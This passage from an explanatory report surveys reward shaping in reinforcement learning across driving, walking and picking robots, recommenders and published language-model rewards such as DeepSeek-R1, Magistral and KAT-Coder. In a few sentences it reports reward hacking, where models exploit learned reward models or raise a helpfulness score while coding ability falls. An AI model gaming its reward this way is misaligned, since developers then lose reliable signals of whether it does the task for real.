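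The table sorts the terms of six of the ten rewards. Knox and colleagues identified the main guidance terms, and the other terms are sorted by their test.

| Task | Terms that measure results | Terms that guide behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −0.1 per tenth of a second; −0.1 for any acceleration, to keep the ride smooth; a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed | None |
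| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | +1 for getting across; −10 for a collision; −0.01 per time step | None |
| Keeping to a desired speed in traffic | Penalty for departing from the desired speed | −0.01 for a lane change |
| Driving at 40 to 80 km/h among slower cars | Reward for speed; −10 for a collision | +0.5 for overtaking; −0.25 for a lane change |
| Driving in a simulated town | Reward for speed, up to a limit; −10 for a collision; −0.1 per time step | Penalty for turning the wheel; −1 for straying more than 2 metres from the middle of the route |
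| Racing in a video game | Speed along the track | Penalties for distance from the middle of the track and for pointing away from its direction |

The car receives a reward at every step in both the crowd and intersection tasks, but neither reward includes guidance, because time, a smooth ride and collisions all matter to the people involved.

The overtaking reward shows how guidance terms can work against each other. A car that pulls out, passes one vehicle and pulls back in gains 0.5 for the pass and loses 0.25 for each lane change. The total is zero, so the car has a reason to overtake only because it can then go faster. If it stays in the outer lane and passes a second vehicle, it keeps the full bonus for that pass. Probably nobody wanted this pattern for its own sake.

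Another of the eight shaped rewards was close to the safe form, although it was not presented as such. It was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and it depends on changes in how much of the car's body overlaps the opposite lane. Moving fully into that lane subtracts 2 points, and moving back restores them. Without discounting, an excursion that ends in the correct lane has no net effect on the total. With a discount of 0.99 per step, which the first author thought the paper had used, a 30-step excursion lowers the total by 2 × (1 − 0.99³⁰), or about 0.5. Jeon and colleagues used the same undiscounted difference on their humanoid, and it leaves the same small amount of direct shaping.

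All of this describes research published before 2021. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that urban driving systems based on reinforcement learning had not got beyond simulation and strictly confined field tests. The 68% is therefore almost no evidence of how common shaping is in production systems, because hardly any existed.

Two of the real-vehicle tests that Tang and colleagues describe handled safety without a shaping term. In one, a car learned to follow a lane by maximising the progress it made before its safety driver intervened. This reward needs no bonus for driving in the middle of the lane, because progress is a result and an intervention is a rough measure of danger. In the other, 100 vehicles ran a learned cruise-control policy intended to smooth the flow of traffic. Engineers limited the policy's commands with hand-set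 thresholds, which kept the safety rules outside the policy.

### Trial and error is a way of working

People discussing how common shaping is also often cite a survey of 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Of those surveyed, 22 (92%) said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. That means writing a reward, training a system on it, and adjusting the reward until the system's behaviour is satisfactory.

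The figure measures how people arrive at a reward, not what the reward contains. Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot sees dented shelves and raises the collision penalty from $100 to its true value of $500. She has used trial and error, but every term in her reward still measures a result. An engineer who adds a bonus for keeping to the middle of the aisle on the first day and never changes it has shaped the reward without trial and error. An engineer can also tune a potential-based shaping term by trial and error without changing the best policy.

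The survey offers some indirect evidence. Booth and colleagues describe experts as searching for a reward that scores well on the real task and also lets the algorithm learn quickly, and people usually shape rewards to speed up learning. In a separate experiment, nearly all of 30 experts shaped a reward for a task that did not need it. But the survey covered only 24 people and asked them a different question.

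Booth and colleagues also overstate the driving review's findings when they cite it as showing that every surveyed publication used trial and error. Researchers behind eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all described some version of trial and error. Knox and colleagues did not learn how the other 11 rewards were designed.

### Robots that walk for a living

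Evidence closer to production comes from robots. Tang and colleagues grade reinforcement learning systems on six levels. Level 0 is simulation only, levels 1 and 2 are laboratory tests, levels 3 and 4 are tests in real working conditions, and level 5 is a commercial product.

Four-legged walking is the most mature field surveyed. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all reported using reinforcement learning in their robots' control systems, for industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue work. Wheeled navigation is far less mature, and most commercial systems still use classical mapping and planning software. At the time of the survey, companies had shown impressive demonstrations of two-legged robots, but there were no public technical reports from which to tell whether they used reinforcement learning.

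In a short conference version of the survey, Tang and colleagues (2025) add that the more mature published methods are at levels 3 and 4, and that "dense and shaped rewards" have been effective in walking and navigation. The companies' announcements show that learned controllers reached customers, but the published rewards belong to methods one or two levels below that.

Dense and shaped rewards are also hard to tell apart in walking. As Tang and colleagues point out, the task is often to match a commanded speed, and the robot can measure its error at every instant, so the reward is dense even without shaping. In navigation, by contrast, the natural reward comes only on arrival.

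Designers of walking robots commonly add guidance to the reward. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review, describes the common approach as a weighted sum of rewards and penalties, with an engineer defining each term and tuning each weight. A typical example, in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), has eleven terms. They cover the robot's speed and turning rate, the orientation and height of its body, symmetrical placement of the feet, and contact with the ground according to a reference pattern. Most of the terms are bell-shaped, with the highest reward when a quantity equals its reference value and less on either side. The designer therefore sets a target for nearly every aspect of the motion.

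Recent work still uses reward shaping. *MPC-Injection* (2026) describes a "fully reward-shaped" task in which a four-legged robot has to follow speed commands. The main reward terms are listed below.

| Term | Weight | What it rewards or penalises | Result or guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | 4.0 | Matching the commanded speed, with little up-and-down motion | Result, except that the limit on bouncing is guidance unless the load needs a steady ride |
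| Turning | 1.0 | Turning in the commanded direction, up to the commanded rate | Result |
| Gait | 1.35 | Feet touching the ground on a fixed schedule, in diagonal pairs | Guidance |
| Air time | 0.75 | Keeping each foot in the air for about a quarter of a second | Guidance |
| Posture | 0.42 | Joints close to a default pose | Guidance |
| Pitch | −2.0 | Tilting forwards or backwards | Guidance, unless a camera or cargo has to stay level |

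The weights are not directly comparable because the terms have different ranges, but the formulas allow a rough comparison of two of them. A robot that matches the commanded speed exactly earns 4.0. If its speed is off by e metres per second, the reward falls to 4 × exp(−e²/0.25), which is about 1.5 for an error of 0.5. The gait term adds 1.35 when all four feet keep to the schedule and nothing when only two do. A speed error of about 0.32 metres per second loses the same 1.35, so with everything else equal, the best policy will miss its commanded speed by up to that much to keep all four feet on schedule instead of two. An operator who only wants the robot to arrive on time would not accept that error for the sake of the gait.

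Other published rewards use much less shaping. Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot simulator, includes default rewards for commercially available robots, and many research groups use them unchanged. According to *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), the default for the Go2, Unitree's small four-legged robot, relies on following the commanded speed plus a weak air-time reward with a weight of 0.125, "to allow gaits to emerge naturally". The default for Boston Dynamics' Spot adds terms for moving diagonal feet together, lifting them to a target height, swinging all four legs for similar lengths of time, not slipping, and keeping the body level. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) says the gait terms are meant to produce "a specific trotting style".

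Spot and the Go2 both walk on four legs and follow speed commands, so most of Spot's extra reward terms can't be necessary for learning to walk. Its designers added them to get a certain gait. The Go2's reward also includes some guidance, since it has a term for the time the robot's feet spend in the air, which buyers don't want for its own sake.

Humanoids get more shaping than four-legged robots. The defaults for Unitree's H1 and G1 humanoids include an air-time reward adapted to two legs, penalties for sliding feet and for letting the hips, arms and torso stray from a default pose, and a large penalty for falling. Only the penalty for falling is clearly based on a result. Two-legged robots fall over more easily, so designers have a better reason to steer them towards a stable posture early in training.

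These defaults are some evidence of how robots on the market are trained, but they come from Nvidia's simulator, and the companies that make the robots may train with different rewards. ANYbotics, for example, might use twice as many reward terms as the simulator, or half as many.

Designers can reduce hand-written guidance by penalising a real operating cost, such as the electricity a robot uses. Tang and colleagues describe work in which minimising energy led a four-legged robot to change smoothly between gaits, which designers often add gait terms to achieve. Another way is to reward the robot for moving like recorded examples, which replaces a long list of terms with a single score. This is still shaping, as is any bonus for resembling a demonstrator.

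### Picking things up on success alone

Warehouse picking is the most promising place to look for a production system without shaping. In the methods Tang and colleagues describe, the robot looks at a pile of objects, chooses among candidate grasps and carries out its choice as a fixed motion. It receives a reward only if it lifts the object. Training uses thousands or even millions of attempts. Tang and colleagues write that similar systems have reportedly entered order fulfilment, and point to Ambi Robotics and Covariant.

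A sparse reward suits this task because the learner makes only one decision per attempt, so the lift or drop that follows can be credited entirely to that decision. A robot that controls its hand continuously on the way to the object makes a sequence of decisions instead, and Tang and colleagues find that this approach has had much less success outside the laboratory.

Reports link the companies' products to a family of similar methods, but no reward has been published for either product. If the companies do train on lifting success alone, shaping is not universal in production.

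Picking is also unusual within manipulation. To teach robots to turn an object in their fingers, researchers commonly train them in simulation with dense rewards. Industry had not widely adopted learned assembly by 2024, although some research systems handled disturbances better than solutions from commercial integrators.

### Where the guidance went

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play in 2017, is the standard example of learning without shaping. Like its predecessor AlphaGo, it trained on the results of games, but it began with random play instead of imitating human experts.

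Two features of its training made such a sparse reward workable. The program played against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was, and it could learn from decisive games whatever its level. It also searched ahead before each move, and training pushed the policy towards the moves that came out best in the search. The policy therefore had a training target for every position, even though the reward came only once per game.

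AlphaZero reached a superhuman level without a shaped reward, in a domain with exact rules, simulation that takes little compute, and an undisputed definition of winning. It was a research system, so its success does not establish what happens in production. It is also not representative of all games, since OpenAI Five, which beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, trained on a shaped reward.

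Robotics has recently moved toward using only sparse rewards, as AlphaZero did. In 2023, Booth and colleagues wrote that sparse rewards are "rarely used in practice". In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine wrote that many recent works on robots use only sparse rewards, and cited ten of them. Three of the ten show what has replaced shaping.

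In *From Imitation to Refinement* (2025), Ankile and colleagues train robots for precise assembly. The robot first learns to imitate demonstrations, then learns through reinforcement learning to correct each action the imitating policy proposes. The reward can be sparse because the robot already gets most of the motion right.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2025) leaves the pretrained policy unchanged. That policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action step by step. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise. The robot can therefore only take actions that the pretrained policy can produce, which rules out most of the aimless movement of an untrained robot.

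The remaining example, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2025), relies on a human operator who watches the robot train and takes over when it goes wrong. The robot's experience therefore includes successful attempts it would not have made alone.

All three leave the reward unshaped and guide learning by other means, much as Sutton and Barto advise. Results from Tsao and colleagues indicate how much the starting point matters. They used π₀, a pretrained model with 3.3 billion parameters that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, on four simulated tasks where it already succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. At a success rate of 20%, the chance that ten attempts in a row all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The untrained warehouse robot, with one success in 4,200, would almost certainly fail all ten. Training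 that started from π₀ and rewarded only success reached a success rate of 90%.

A pretrained policy isn't always enough, though. Tsao and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer, and covering a knife with a cloth. The starting policy had learned from more than 60,000 recorded robot trajectories, and a person signalled each success. With only that signal, the robot did not improve on the corn cob and drawer tasks.

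A robot arm learned all three tasks to a success rate above 80% when Tsao and colleagues added a shaping reward. They trained a classifier to tell the robot's earlier successful attempts from its failures, rather than writing the reward by hand. The robot earns a bonus for situations and actions that are more typical of the successes. The added reward has upper and lower limits so that no single step can dominate. Tsao and colleagues prove that a policy that is best under the combined reward is also best for task success, provided that actions have predictable results and the estimates come from exact counts. A real arm meets neither condition, so the proof gives reason to expect good behaviour there but does not guarantee it.

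Their results therefore qualify their remark about the field. Sparse rewards are now a normal choice for robots that start with some competence, but the people who use them are still looking for ways to restore guidance.

### Recommender systems and the proxy problem

Recommender systems are in production on a very large scale. Netflix and YouTube have both published on how they train recommenders with stand-ins for long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is hard to train on directly because it may become clear only after months, when a subscriber renews or leaves, and by then she has seen thousands of recommendations. Clicks, viewing time and ratings arrive within minutes or days.

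Most of these signals are better described as proxies than as shaping, even though they are denser than the result the company wants. Predicting from this week's viewing whether someone will still subscribe next year is an attempt to measure the result itself, and a perfect prediction would be exactly what the company wants. A bonus for recommending a wide range of genres, however, would be shaping if the company cares about variety only because it expects people who watch many genres to stay.

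Viewing time could be either a result the company wants or a stand-in for one. A service that sells advertising earns money from each extra hour, so hours watched are part of its objective. For a service with a flat subscription, they are at best a sign that people like what they see. Even if two competitors gave viewing time the same weight, an outsider would need to know each company's business model to tell which role it plays.

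### Inferring production rewards from published ones

None of the rewards above comes from a company's own description of a controller it shipped. Any estimate of how common shaping is in production is therefore an inference from related evidence, and it is stronger for some systems than for others.

The evidence that shaping is common is strongest for walking robots. Companies say they use reinforcement learning, the academic methods closest to their products nearly always include shaping terms, and even the simplest default reward for a commercial robot has one. Most four-legged robots with learned controllers were therefore probably trained on shaped rewards, though a list of reward terms from a single manufacturer would be better evidence than all of the papers together.

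Commercial pressure could increase or reduce the number of shaping terms. A company whose robots wear out their joints or frighten bystanders will add terms for wear and noise, but those measure real harms to the company or its customers. A company also has more data and engineers than a university laboratory, and could use them to develop better starting policies instead of adding shaping terms. But customers tend to distrust a machine that moves strangely, and a gait term is an easy way to make it look normal.

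The inference fails for cars because the count covers research on a technology that was then barely in use on roads. For picking robots, it suggests rewards for success alone rather than shaping. Shaping in physical systems is therefore probably common where a robot has to learn a long sequence of movements from scratch, and much less common where each attempt is a single decision or training starts from a policy that already partly works. Language models start with far more competence than any of these robots, and some of their developers publish what they reward.

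## How common shaping is in language-model training

Robot makers almost never publish the rewards behind their deployed systems, but language-model developers sometimes do for models that anyone can use. Their technical reports are therefore the most direct evidence on whether production systems depend on shaping. The published rewards for the latest reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, all include something besides correctness, so the reports only partly support the common description of these models as trained solely on whether the answer is right.

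### Reward models and verifiable rewards

Language models get their rewards from two main sources. The older one is the reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another model, which is better. They then usually adjust the network until its scores predict those choices through the formula

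P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A leads by 1 point, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95%. Once the scores fit the judges' choices, the language model is trained to earn high scores.

The scores become less reliable as that training goes on. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, and the reward model has learned from a tiny fraction of them. As the language model changes, its answers resemble that fraction less and less. Pan and colleagues point out that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and that even small changes in wording can shift its score substantially.

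The newer method uses verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it keeps the training objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a check of whether the answer is correct. The reward is positive if it is and zero otherwise. In mathematics, the check compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it runs the code against tests.

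The reward is called "outcome-only" because the check applies only to the finished text. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) define the verifiable reward as a fixed program that scores this text, with no reward for intermediate steps. They compare this setup to a contextual bandit, a learning problem with one decision per attempt, because training can treat the whole answer as a single decision. The picking robots that learn only from whether they lifted the object face the same kind of problem.

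A reward is "verifiable" if a program can compute it by checking the answer, whether or not the check is for correctness. A program can check whether an answer has the right headings as easily as whether it has the right number. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, counts format constraints among rule-based rewards. A developer can therefore truthfully say that every reward was verifiable even if some did not measure correctness.

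### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: correctness and format

The best-documented case comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experiment in reinforcement learning without prior training on worked examples, and R1, the version meant for users.

In the introduction, DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero's reward was "solely based on the correctness of final predictions". The section on reward design gives a different formula:

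reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward and the format reward have equal weight. The accuracy reward checks a mathematical answer against the key, or compiles a program and runs it on test cases. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, which DeepSeek says makes the reasoning easier to interpret and analyse.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its initial accuracy helps explain why such a sparse reward worked. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving every problem, all 16 answers would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so this would have happened far more often on the hardest ones.

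Group-relative training also limits the format reward, which has no further effect once the model always uses the format. Suppose accuracy and format are each worth 1 point. Early in training, four wrong answers, two of them with tags, earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the model learns to use the tags. Later, four tagged answers, one of them correct, earn 2, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the group's mean removes the point they share, so the advantages are the same as for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

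R1-Zero's training also included a KL penalty. For each answer, DeepSeek computed

D = q − log q − 1

where q is the answer's probability under a reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. If training has doubled an answer's probability, q is 0.5 and D is about 0.19. DeepSeek multiplied D by 0.001, so the penalty for that answer is about 0.0002.

DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps during a training run of 10,400 steps. The penalty for diverging from the reference model therefore limited how fast the model changed more than how far it ended up from where it started. This made it a weaker form of guidance than a permanent penalty for diverging from the starting model.

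DeepSeek put the KL penalty in the training objective, beside the reward. PPO, the other common method, subtracts a KL term from the reward at every token. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* warns that the PPO penalty adds up over the answer and so may unintentionally penalise length. Training can therefore favour short answers even when the reward has no length term. For example, with a coefficient of 0.001 and an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1.

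### DeepSeek-R1: readable language and human preferences

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects that this happened because the base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

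If 950 words out of 1,000 are in the target language, the model earns 0.95, which DeepSeek added directly to the rest of the reward. If accuracy and format are again worth 1 point each, a correct answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language earns 2.5, which is still more than the 2 points for a wrong answer entirely in the right language.

The language reward matters more when all the answers to a question are correct. Suppose four correct answers have language scores of 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.022, so the answers' advantages become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang's household agents went wrong through similar rescaling, but nothing comparable happened to R1.

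DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas it declined steadily without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and scores on a coding benchmark were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text.

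Under the behavioural usage, whether this reward counts as shaping depends on who reads the reasoning. If users do, a readable language is part of the result, and a small loss in coding performance is acceptable. If the reasoning is hidden and only the answer matters, the reward restricts how the model thinks and makes it slightly worse at the task.

DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, such as writing, that have no answer key. To train the helpfulness model, it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with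 answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored both the reasoning and the summary.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model in response takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score individual steps. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, DeepSeek abandoned them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and because it concluded that a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

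The *Nature* supplement gives an example of the problem with the helpfulness model. Over about 700 training steps, the trained model's helpfulness score rose while its success rate on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. Users want helpful answers, so the helpfulness score was a bad proxy for a goal rather than a reward for a means to one.

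### What other developers reward

*Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's first reasoning models, has a section titled "Reward shaping". Unusually, it lists the weight of every reward component.

- **Format.** An answer that breaks the required format earns 0, and nothing else about it is graded. Any other answer earns 0.1.
- **Correctness.** A correct answer earns a further 0.9. The checker recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and a program has to pass all of 20 randomly chosen tests.
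- **Length.** Near the maximum length, a penalty grows in a straight line from 0 to −0.1. If the limit were 30,000 tokens and the penalty began at 26,000, an answer of 28,000 tokens would lose 0.05.
- **Language.** An answer earns 0.1 if the question, the reasoning and the answer are all in one language.

With these weights, a correct answer that follows the format always scores higher than a wrong one. The lowest score for such a correct answer is 0.9, when it is too long and mixes languages, while the highest score for a wrong answer is 0.2. However, a correct answer without the required tags scores 0, which is less than a wrong answer with them. Mistral also rescaled across a larger batch instead of dividing by each group's standard deviation, so a difference of 0.1 within one group stays small relative to differences of 0.9 in others.

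Mistral removed the KL penalty because it had found that the model drifts far from its starting point anyway, and that keeping a copy of the original model for comparison wasn't worth the computing power.

To make a sparse reward usable, developers put much of their effort into selecting problems, which does not change the reward. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000 after removing those it could not check reliably and then those its models always or never solved. It also removed problems where most of a model's attempts gave the same answer but the answer key gave a different one, because in those cases the key is probably wrong.

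Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that penalises correct answers longer than 25,600 tokens and wrong answers shorter than 3,702 tokens. The penalty on long correct answers could reflect a real drawback, because long answers take time and money. The penalty on short wrong answers is one of the clearest examples of behavioural shaping in any of these reports. A user who is going to get a wrong answer would rather get it quickly, so this penalty can't reflect a drawback for the user and is there to make the model keep working when it hasn't solved the problem. Microsoft also penalises repeated phrases and overrides the accuracy reward with −0.5 for an answer that never ends properly and −1.0 for a badly marked reasoning section.

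*Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines a rule-based reward for correct results with a limit on length. Moonshot sets a token budget for each problem from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. Training alternates between phases with and without this limit. When the limit applies, a correct answer over the budget gets no reward if the model already solves that problem often enough. When Moonshot applied this method to an earlier model, answers became 25–30% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy.

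Moonshot's rewards for visual tasks give partial credit. When the model outlines an object, the reward is the area shared by its outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Two outlines that share 60 square centimetres and together cover 100 give a reward of 0.6. This reward is dense, but it measures the quality of the result, so it isn't shaping in the behavioural sense. It is less clear whether partial credit for counting objects is shaping, since a count that is off by one is useless to some users. Moonshot also added temporary bonuses to teach the model to divide work among several agents.

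*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the most heavily shaped reward of the group. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, offers the model as a service for programmers. The reward design, which the company calls a "reward shaping framework", has ten rule-based components. The largest is a score for passing every test, both those that expose the bug and those that check nothing else has broken. Seven components cover the agent's behavior, including malformed or repeated tool calls, garbled text, and temporary files left behind. The last two give partial credit to failed attempts, one for tests passed and the other for finding the right files.

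The file-search component uses the F₂ score, a standard measure that combines precision P (the share of retrieved files that are relevant) with recall R (the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved):

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

If two files are relevant, an agent that retrieves ten files including both has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.56. An agent that retrieves only one file, a relevant one, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and also scores 0.56. The formula therefore tolerates a broad search as long as the agent misses little.

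Kuaishou also trained a judge to look for bad habits, such as not reproducing a bug before trying to fix it, or not running the relevant tests afterwards. This training also used reinforcement learning. The judge's reward was the share of human-marked faults it found, minus a penalty for every fault it reported that people had not marked.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how DeepSeek's approach has changed since R1. Users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort, each trained with a different length penalty. For the highest level, DeepSeek adds a prompt instruction to reason exhaustively, which influences the length of reasoning without using a reward. DeepSeek still uses rules or tests for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output a single score with a generative reward model, which evaluates answers against a written rubric. It uses reinforcement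 learning to train the same network to both write and judge answers.

Learned judges are becoming more common again. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on its answers to open-ended questions. Voting over six judgments raised the model's average accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 87.0% to 89.6%. In 2025, DeepSeek and Microsoft cited reward hacking as a reason not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. By 2026, Moonshot was using judges in addition to verified rewards for coding and search agents, with several rubrics to make hacking harder, and Kuaishou was using a judge to grade how its agent debugs.

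### Eight rewards compared

The table compares the seven models above with OpenAI's InstructGPT, which represents practice before verifiable rewards. A blank cell means the available description doesn't mention the term, though the developer may still have used it.

| Model | Outcome reward | Format | Length | Language | Tool use or behaviour | KL penalty | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
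| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | | | | | | Subtracted from the reward at each token | Reward model trained on human preferences |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Correct answer or tests passed | Tags around reasoning; same weight as accuracy | | | | 0.001; reference replaced every 400 steps | None on reasoning tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | As R1-Zero | As R1-Zero | | Share of words in the target language | | 0.001 | Helpfulness and safety, for general requests |
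| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | Correct answer, scaled by length | −0.5 or −1.0 for violations | Penalty if correct and over 25,600 tokens, or wrong and under 3,702 | | Penalty for repetition | | None |
| Magistral Medium (Mistral, 2025) | 0.9 | 0.1, and required for any reward | 0 to −0.1 near the limit | 0.1 | | Removed | |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | Rule-based; partial credit on visual tasks | | Token budget in alternate phases | | Temporary bonuses for parallel agents | Squared log-ratio to the previous policy | Generative, with several rubrics |
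| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Rules or tests, where a task is easy to check | | Different penalty for each level of effort | | | | Generative, with rubrics |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (Kuaishou, 2026) | All tests passed; largest weight | Garbled text and misplaced tool calls | Redundant text | | Tool-call errors, leftover files, file search, partial tests | None in the stated objective | Judge of debugging habits |

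For each of DeepSeek-V4 and KAT-Coder-V2.5, developers first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different fields. They then trained one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the final model had written. This step, called on-policy distillation, has no task reward. But the final model copies behaviour its teachers learned from their rewards, so it makes sense to count it as shaped if those rewards were shaped.

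Under the **loose** usage, all eight rewards include shaping.

Seven use shaping in the strict sense, because each has a stated reward for correctness and at least one term that changes it. Phi-4-reasoning's length rule and Kimi's budget modify the accuracy reward instead of adding to it, but the difference between the modified and original rewards can serve as F. InstructGPT is the exception, because neither a reward model nor a KL penalty meets the strict definition.

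Under the **behavioural** usage, four rewards clearly include shaping:

- Phi-4-reasoning penalises short wrong answers.
- KAT-Coder-V2.5 rewards finding files and reproducing bugs, which a programmer who receives a working fix has no separate reason to want.
- Kimi K2.5 had bonuses for using parallel agents.
- Magistral's length penalty warns the model that it is approaching the cutoff. Mistral gives that warning as the purpose of the penalty, and does not mention the cost of long answers to users.

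Magistral is the most debatable of the four, because shorter answers do also save users time.

Whether InstructGPT, R1-Zero and R1 count as examples of shaping depends mainly on whether the KL penalty does. The penalty counts most clearly as shaping in InstructGPT, and less clearly in the two DeepSeek models, whose reference model changes during training. The DeepSeek models' format reward adds little to the case if another program uses the tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. Kimi's penalty compares the model with the one from the previous update, so it mostly keeps each update small and barely guides the final behaviour.

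In the remaining case, DeepSeek-V4, users who select a faster mode want shorter answers, so the length penalties measure something they asked for. Its rubrics may reward good results or a particular way of reaching them, depending on the criteria they contain.

The behavioural count is therefore four out of eight for certain, or seven if every KL penalty counts, with one undecided. This is not an estimate for the industry, because the reports come from companies willing to publish their methods, six of the eight models date from 2025 or later and come from Chinese and European developers, and three of them are from DeepSeek. The sample still shows that shaping is ordinary practice in deployed language models, and that most of the extra terms are small rules about form, length and conduct. Only Kuaishou rewards the intermediate stages of a task in detail close to what is common for walking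 robots.

### The closest to outcome-only

R1-Zero is the strongest candidate for a model that learned from outcomes alone. Its reward had no length or language terms and no learned judge, and DeepSeek deliberately avoided telling it how to reason. Besides the outcome reward, training used only a format reward, which stops having an effect once every answer complies, and a very weak KL penalty.

Its training also limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit rose. An answer cut off before it reaches a conclusion can't earn the accuracy reward, so this rule of the environment, which no developer can avoid in some form, penalises long reasoning.

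R1-Zero has the purest published recipe, but it is weak evidence about production because DeepSeek released it as a research result. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek added the language reward and the preference models, mostly to supply qualities that a check of the final answer can't measure.

Even toy experiments rarely reward correctness alone. Clay and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards in a task where a model had to produce a particular film quotation. Their sparse reward checked only whether the quotation appeared, so they had to add a length penalty to keep the model from rambling until it happened to include the right words. In a second task, a single AIME problem, the reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their general training objective still includes a KL penalty, which they say prevents reward hacking and keeps the model's language fluent.

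Mistral trained without that penalty, so it isn't essential. A developer could also leave it out, use R1-Zero's reward, and drop the format term by using a checker that finds the answer wherever it appears. Nothing in these reports suggests that this recipe would fail on mathematics. The resulting model might be unpleasant to use, however, since R1-Zero was trained with nearly the same recipe and mixed languages and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

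### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The companies behind many of the most widely used models disclose much less. OpenAI's InstructGPT is well documented, but it dates from 2022. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, but it did not say what the reward was. Anthropic has described constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles and those comparisons train a reward model. Google has said that it trained Gemini 2.5 with both verifiable and model-based rewards.

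These statements show that all three companies have used learned judges, and that Google has combined them with verifiable rewards. They don't list the reward terms or their weights, so they don't show whether a current model had a format reward, a length penalty or a bonus for using tools in a certain way. A company may also have trained a particular release differently from its general description of the method.

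Outsiders can measure how the models behave, but they can't reliably infer the reward from that behaviour. Moonshot found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 15,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, compared with 25,000 for Kimi K2.5, at nearly the same accuracy. A length penalty could explain the difference, but so could three things that don't involve shaping: concise training examples, a better starting model, or a limit imposed when the model runs.

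## What shaping gains in training

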